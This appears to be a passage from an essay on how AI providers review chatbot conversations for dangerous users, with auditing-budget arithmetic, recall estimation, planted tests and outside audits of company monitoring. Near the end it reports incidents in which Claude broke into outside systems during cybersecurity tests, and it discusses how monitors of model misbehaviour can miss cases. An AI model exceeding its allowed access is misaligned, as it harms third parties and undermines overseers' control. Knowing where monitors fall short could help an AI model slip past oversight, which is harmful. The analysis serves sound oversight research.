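The fourth premise carries over fairly well, and OpenAI accepts something like it in its policy. But public peril is easier to recognise when there is a known victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to extend the duty to a case in which a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then did so. If Van Rootselaar described shootings without naming anyone, even a therapist in California might have had no duty to warn.

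The facts of *Tarasoff* also suggest that calling the police is not always enough. The psychologist called them, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and she was killed. OpenAI's published test concerns notifying law enforcement and does not mention warning the intended victim. If the police find Daniel calm and polite, Ellis may never learn that anyone was worried.

A court could instead hold that a company takes on a duty when it sets up a review team and people rely on that team. Because the duty would depend on what the company knew, the company could lower its legal risk by reading less, and zero data retention (ZDR) would help it avoid lawsuits as well as protect customers. A law that imposed a duty to warn would also have to set a minimum standard for checking conversations, which Canada's government says its bill would not do in general.

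### What happened to homicide rates after duty-to-warn laws

After *Tarasoff*, many American states adopted some form of the duty. Some required therapists to warn, others merely allowed it, and states acted in different years. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate how the laws affected homicide. In outline, such a model is

log(homicide rate in state s, year t) = state effect + year effect + β · (mandatory law in force) + other factors + error

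The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national rises and falls. The coefficient β compares the change in homicide in states that adopted a mandatory law with the change over the same years in states that did not. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%.

The proposed explanation is again the argument from trust, along with the possibility that therapists avoid dangerous patients, so fewer of these patients get treatment that might have stopped them from harming someone.

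The study deserves attention because it measures deaths, which most research on crisis lines has not done. But its data is state-level, so it can't show that anybody left therapy. Homicide rates also swung sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for other reasons, such as the crack trade. If those swings were different in states with mandatory laws, the estimated effect of the laws could include that difference.

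The size of the effect is a further reason for caution, though its direction is more believable. Suppose people who might otherwise have been in therapy commit 10% of all homicides. For the total to rise by 5%, homicides by this group would have to rise by 50%, which is a lot to attribute to a rule that many patients have never heard of.

The finding also applies only partly to chatbots. Therapy may prevent some violence, but there is much less evidence that talking to a chatbot does. If fear of referral drives angry users away from ChatGPT, they may lose little treatment, but society loses a chance to notice them. Some would move to a model running on their own computer, where nobody reviews their conversations.

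Edwards's result concerns laws that require a warning, and such a duty would probably distort a company's judgement more than a therapist's. If a company misses a killer, it faces dozens of lawsuits and its chief executive has to apologise. Someone like Daniel, whom two officers visit because of chapter nine of his novel, is unlikely to sue and may never find out why they came. A company with a duty to warn would therefore refer too many people. A law that permits disclosure without requiring it, with published criteria and error rates, gives a reviewer more room to decide that a passage is fiction.

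## How a privacy limit reduces what human reviewers can find

A company can warn, ban or refer a dangerous user only after a reviewer has opened the right conversation. Privacy protections let fewer people open conversations and hide part of the content, so reviewers find fewer dangerous users. Simple arithmetic shows how large that loss is. Some protections reduce detection far more than others, and one kind of loss never appears in a company's own figures.

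### The budget formula

The auditing budget, B, is the number of conversations that people can review in one day. If reviewers open R flagged conversations at random and the detector's precision is p, they open on average R·p real cases and R·(1 − p) harmless conversations. Opening a harmless conversation exposes it needlessly.

Now suppose the company caps needless exposures at E a day. R·(1 − p) can't exceed E, so R can't exceed E/(1 − p). Staff capacity sets its own limit, and the lower of the two determines how many conversations reviewers can open:

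R = the smaller of B and E/(1 − p)

A reviewer may also open a real case and fail to recognise it, perhaps because redaction has hidden the detail that mattered. If she recognises a real case with probability q, then

real cases found = R · p · q

This number is the effective auditing budget. If there are fewer than R flags, reviewers simply read them all.

When a harm is rare, nearly all flagged conversations are false alarms (1 − p is close to 1), so a cap on needless exposures is almost a cap on reading. At a precision of 0.9%, a cap of 1,000 needless exposures allows only 1,009 reads. When this cap is the limit that restricts reading, reviewers find E·q·p/(1 − p) real cases. Doubling a low precision roughly doubles that number without adding needless exposures.

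### A worked example

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. It flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 0.9%. The detector in the opening example wrongly flagged harmless conversations at ten times this rate, but it had the same precision because the harm was ten times as common. These numbers and those in the variations below are invented.

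With no privacy limit, reviewers can read 3,000 flags a day and recognise 95% of the real cases they open. About 0.89% of flags are real cases, so reviewers find about 25 a day (3,000 × 0.0089 × 0.95). Even then, they never open most of the 90 real cases that the software flagged.

The company then limits reviewers to opening 1,000 harmless conversations a day and redacts the text. Redaction lowers q, the share of dangerous conversations that reviewers recognise when they read them, to 0.80. Reviewers now open 1,009 conversations a day, about nine of which are dangerous, and recognise seven of those. The new rules spare nearly 2,000 harmless people a day from having a stranger read their conversations, but reviewers miss 18 more of the dangerous conversations each day.

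Most of that loss comes from the cap. Reviewers would find about nine cases with the cap alone and about 21 with redaction alone. A company that wants to protect privacy while reducing safety as little as possible should therefore redact first, at least if redaction lowers q no more than it does here.

A daily cap can also leave messages unread because of when they were sent. If flags arrive evenly and reviewers start at midnight, they will reach the cap before 2:30 a.m. Daniel wrote his messages in the evening, so nobody would read them that day.

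A second automated filter changes the result much more than either privacy rule. Suppose it reduces the 10,090 flags to 720 and keeps 72 of the 90 real cases. Precision rises to 10%, and reviewers can read all 720 without reaching the cap. They find about 58 real cases, eight times as many as before, with about a third fewer needless exposures. That is also more than twice as many real cases as reviewers found with no privacy limit and no second filter.

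| Situation | Conversations read | Precision | q | Needless exposures | Real cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff capacity of 3,000, no privacy limit | 3,000 | 0.9% | 0.95 | 2,973 | 25 |
| Cap of 1,000 needless exposures, redacted text | 1,009 | 0.9% | 0.80 | 1,000 | 7 |
| Second filter added | 720 | 10% | 0.80 | 648 | 58 |
| Six cleared reviewers, working more slowly | 600 | 10% | 0.80 | 540 | 48 |
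| 30% of traffic closed to staff as well | 504 | 10% | 0.80 | 454 | 40 |

The filter discards 18 of the 90 real cases, so no person will see them. But without the filter, reviewers working under the same cap would have found only seven.

Sorting the flags by severity works in a similar way. If the 1,000 highest-scoring flags include 45 of the 90 real cases, reviewers who start at the top will find 36 of them and stay within the cap. But they will never reach a real case with a low score, whereas random selection gives every flag some chance of review. A company could reserve a tenth of its reads for randomly chosen flags, partly to check whether the scores are reliable. Research on overseeing AI agents that might misbehave also examines how best to use a limited number of human audits.

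### Slower reviews, fewer reviewers and closed traffic

The last two rows of the table add reductions in review capacity that a company may not think of as privacy limits. Suppose the original capacity came from 20 reviewers who each read 150 conversations a day, at about three minutes apiece. If requesting access and opening a conversation level by level raise the average to nearly five minutes, each reviewer can read only 100. If the company then clears just six of the 20 for sensitive material, B falls to 600. That is fewer than the 720 flags waiting, so reviewers find 48 real cases instead of 58.

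The provider's staff may also be unable to read some conversations, because of a contract or the system's design. If this is true of 30% of conversations, and harm is as common in them as in the rest, 504 readable flags remain. Six reviewers can read 600, so they can read all of these and find 40 real cases, and the shortage of staff no longer matters. Hiring a seventh reviewer or doubling the cap would find no more cases. A company therefore needs to know which limit is the tightest before it relaxes any of them.

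The assumption that harm is spread evenly is optimistic, because people planning serious misuse have a reason to choose accounts that nobody at the provider can read. If half of the harmful conversations were in those accounts, reviewers would find only about 29. The customers' own staff might find some of the others, but the provider would have no reliable count.

A reviewer's accuracy also varies. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a reviewer who recognises 95% of real cases in a training set that is half harmful will probably do worse in a queue where 99% of flags are false. Tamkin and colleagues point out that reading conversations is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing content. If only six people are allowed to do all the reading, q may fall during a shift.

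### How precise are real detectors?

AI companies publish almost no figures on how often their flags on chats are correct. Some of the best figures come from American schools, where software such as Gaggle searches what students write on school accounts for signs of danger. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, describes an Associated Press analysis of records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework.

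A precision of slightly over a third is far better than the 0.9% in the worked example. One reason is that Gaggle looks for a wide range of concerns, including self-harm, which is much more common among teenagers than planned violence. Gaggle also combines AI with human moderators, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, so many false flags may never have reached the school.

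The figure also depends on what counts as a real case. Lawrence officials said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If "dozens" means 50, only about 4% of the alerts involved imminent danger, and the rest of the "real" third concerned something milder. A single precision figure for all kinds of flags doesn't show this difference.

Counting what officials did after alerts doesn't measure the share of alerts that were correct. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, but this doesn't establish that 72 children were in danger. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends. A count that treated arrests as successes would have included hers.

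Even the officials' verdicts can be wrong, and the people affected may be the only ones who can correct them. Students in a Lawrence photography class had to go to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their photos for nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from their online storage, but some students had copies and could show that it was a false alarm. The district later adjusted the settings. A chatbot user who never learns of a review can't correct the reviewer in this way, so an AI company's own precision figure may include mistakes that nobody has challenged.

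The Associated Press got its numbers through a public records request, which doesn't work on a private company. Lurye notes that the vendors keep their false-alert rates private. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor students. Ten reported using AI to flag activity, and only six reported having people review the flags. They also note a lack of research on whether the products work.

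The Lawrence school district let its Gaggle contract end in the summer of 2025. Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, reports that the district moved to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring. The district can learn little about ManagedMethods from the Gaggle figures, so it would have to collect new ones.

### 133 million exchanges and 92 human readings

Anthropic has published the counts from one large review of AI conversations. The conversations came from contractors who rate and test its models on special platforms, not from ordinary users. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

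Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

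People therefore read only 92 transcripts from a vast collection. None of the 62 that looked most like misuse actually were. They also could not tell from this reading whether Claude had missed anything in the exchanges it did not flag.

### Why missed cases stay invisible

Reviewers' verdicts gradually reveal a detector's precision. In the worked example with the cap and no second filter, reviewers open about nine real cases a day. If they judge every case correctly, one day's verdicts are consistent with a precision between about 0.4% and 1.7%, and a month's verdicts narrow the range to between 0.8% and 1.0%.

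If staff may open only flagged conversations, they cannot measure recall, the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags, however long the company waits. Imagine two companies whose detectors each flag 90 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations a day. One company has 100 harmful conversations a day, so its recall is 90%, while the other has 900, so its recall is 10%. Reviewers at both companies see the same flags and write the same reports, because the harmful conversations the detectors missed, 10 at the first company and 810 at the second, are among those nobody may open.

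Some of the cases that reviewers miss come to light when a user commits a crime and journalists or police find the chats. These cases are a poor sample because they leave out attacks that failed, suicides where the family never looked at the phone, and everyone who changed their mind.

Reviewers can measure misses directly by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they find harm in some of them, the company can estimate how much there is overall. Usually they will find none, and the company can then use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on how much harm could still be there.

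Let m be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. One random conversation is harmless with probability 1 − m, so n random conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on m with 95% confidence, find the value at which a completely clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is very close to −m. So n · m ≈ 3, and

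m ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read n random conversations and find no harm, the rate of missed harm is probably no higher than 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 conversations therefore suggests a rate of at most about one in 1,000. To support a limit of one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random conversations and find none.

Reading 300,000 conversations would take the company's whole staff 100 days at 3,000 a day. Under a cap of 1,000 needless exposures a day, it would take 300 days, and nobody could review any flags during that time. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real cases they read, they would need to read 375,000 conversations to support the same claim.

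Even then, the company could claim only that its recall is at least 47%, although the true figure is 90%. One missed case in 100,000 would be 100 a day across 10 million conversations, and the detector catches 90 (90 ÷ 190 = 47%). To show that recall is at least 80%, reviewers would have to read about 1.3 million conversations without finding a real case. A sample that large would probably include one, which would raise the upper limit on missed cases again.

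Reading randomly chosen conversations is much more practical for studying common problems than rare ones. If a kind of distress appears in one conversation in 200, a company can learn a good deal about whether its detector misses it by reading a few thousand conversations. Planned mass violence is so much rarer that the company would have to open the chats of a very large number of innocent people, which is hard to defend.

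The rule also applies to the 30 transcripts that Anthropic's staff chose at random from 378. Finding no clearly concerning misuse in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to about one in ten, or nearly 40 of the 378. Even if people read 300,000 of the exchanges that Claude did not flag and found none harmful, up to about 1,300 of the 133 million could still be harmful.

A company can reduce the reading needed by sampling where missed cases are most likely. Suppose 1% of its unflagged traffic, or 100,000 conversations a day, scored just below the detector's threshold. If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 from that group and find no misuse, that limits the group's missed cases to one in 1,000, which is again 100 a day, with a hundredth of the reading. But this limit covers only conversations that scored near the threshold. An attacker who writes in a way that is new to the detector would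 be in the other 99%.

### Planted test cases

Companies can also estimate recall without reading users' conversations. Staff can write harmful conversations, send them through the system as if they came from users, and count how many the detector flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall on conversations of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94%.

The company can also test a reviewer by planting invented threats among the flags in her queue and estimating q from the share she recognises. Invented threats would also work well in the comparison of full and redacted text proposed earlier, because the company already knows the right answers. Airport security software similarly inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. Planting threats also makes realistic cases less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert.

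Planted cases would have been particularly useful on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The internal setting that turned off blocking there also turned off logging, so no flags reached any reviewer. When no flags arrive, reviewers can't tell whether the detector is off or has found nothing. A planted request for help with a biological weapon, sent every week, would have revealed the fault in the first week instead of the eleventh month.

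Planted test conversations are limited to what staff can imagine. If staff write them from the same examples that trained the detector, it will score well on them but may still miss conversations with real users, who make spelling mistakes, change the subject and use slang that the staff don't know. Anonymised wording from confirmed past cases would make the tests more realistic, but would still draw only on cases that somebody caught. Recall on planted cases therefore probably overstates recall on real ones.

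### Volunteered conversations and staff accounts

Another option is to ask users for permission. If 1% of conversations came from people who had agreed to human safety review, the company in the example could draw its random sample from 100,000 conversations a day. Reading a harmless conversation would still expose private information, but the user would have agreed to the review.

Someone planning an attack is unlikely to agree to human review, so finding nothing worrying in a sample of volunteers' conversations is very little evidence about planned violence among other users. Such a sample is better evidence about suicide risk, because a person may agree to review while feeling well and go through a crisis six months later, with the permission still in place. A company that relies on such permission should remind people of it from time to time, even though some will withdraw it as a result.

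Employees can volunteer too, and a company can easily ask them afterwards what they meant, which it can't do with most users. Staff accounts are therefore useful for testing whether reviewers interpret ambiguous messages correctly, but they are a bad guide to how common harm is. Of the 1,197 high-risk transcripts on the contractor platforms, 63% came from Anthropic's own teams using the same infrastructure. People who work on AI safety may ask a model alarming questions as part of their job, and few would discuss a real crisis on an account their employer reads. Some employees may also feel they can't refuse to volunteer.

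### Automated audits

Software can read conversations that human reviewers are not allowed to see. A company could run a slower, more capable model over all its stored conversations, including unflagged ones, and compare the results with those of its usual detector. Clio already does something similar for groups of conversations, and Anthropic used it to discover that its classifiers were missing sexual content in translations. However, the analyses in the Clio paper excluded business customers, and an audit with the same exclusion would miss much of the traffic.

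With two detectors, a company can estimate the number of cases that both of them missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the ordinary detector flags 90 real cases and the auditing model flags 80, with 72 in both groups. The auditing model has found 80% of the detector's cases. If it is equally good at finding the others, its own 80 cases are 80% of the total, so there are about 100 harmful conversations:

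total ≈ 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

Reviewers still have to read the conversations the auditing model flags to confirm which flags are correct, and access rules must permit this. But they read a few hundred or a few thousand suspicious conversations instead of 300,000 random ones.

The method assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful when both are language models with similar training. If another 100 users describe their plans in code words that both models miss, the formula still gives 100 when the true number is 200. An auditing model from a different company might make different mistakes, but sending it users' conversations would create another privacy problem.

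For this reason, a person should check some of the conversations the auditing model has cleared. The company could let staff read a small random sample each month, tell users about this practice, and record every reading in the access log. A small sample can't rule out rare misses, but it can expose large failures, such as poor performance in one language.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company used automated audits to look for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Users' privacy did not limit the search because the transcripts came from tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates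 AI models, and it contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall, since a search with only 47% recall would do so about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still because Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search. The earlier search had failed because it wasn't given the relevant files, a problem that a better detector would not have fixed.

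### What METR could verify about Anthropic's monitoring

A company that estimates how much its own monitoring misses has an incentive to accept a low figure, so outside checks matter. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report's appendix on monitoring the internal use of Anthropic's models covers tests of the automated monitors and their limitations. These monitors look for misbehaviour by Claude, not by users, but outsiders have the same difficulty estimating what either kind of monitoring misses.

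Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could check whether its reasoning was sound and whether the evidence it presented supported its conclusions, and they could compare that evidence with what the public would see. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to the safeguards.

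The reviewers had only a report to read, so they could not search the transcripts for misbehaviour that the monitors had missed. This meant they could find faults in Anthropic's account of its recall but could not measure recall themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, but it did neither, and the conclusions did not change during its checks before publication.

An earlier review shows why independent searching is valuable. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. This is an informal version of the two-detector method, since a second observer who quickly finds something new has good reason to think the first missed other things too.

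An outside evaluator can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research, not monitoring. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose this and describe what was missing, so readers can judge how far they are relying on its word.

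OpenAI announced a closer form of checking in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, including METR, that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. METR will look for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can examine samples of the model's behaviour and the monitoring records for that run, so it should be able to study missed cases more directly than it could from Anthropic's report.

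NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes access under the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. GovAI's proposal *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A single visit measures a monitor only as it is at the time, and the company may change the monitor's threshold the next month.

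OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Extending them to flagged user conversations would let another stranger read Daniel's chats. To avoid this, an outside assessor could write several hundred threats, cries for help and convincing pieces of crime fiction, send them from ordinary-looking accounts at times the company doesn't know, and record which ones led to a warning, a ban or an offer of help. The company's staff could not prepare for the test, and the assessor would not have to read any user's conversations.
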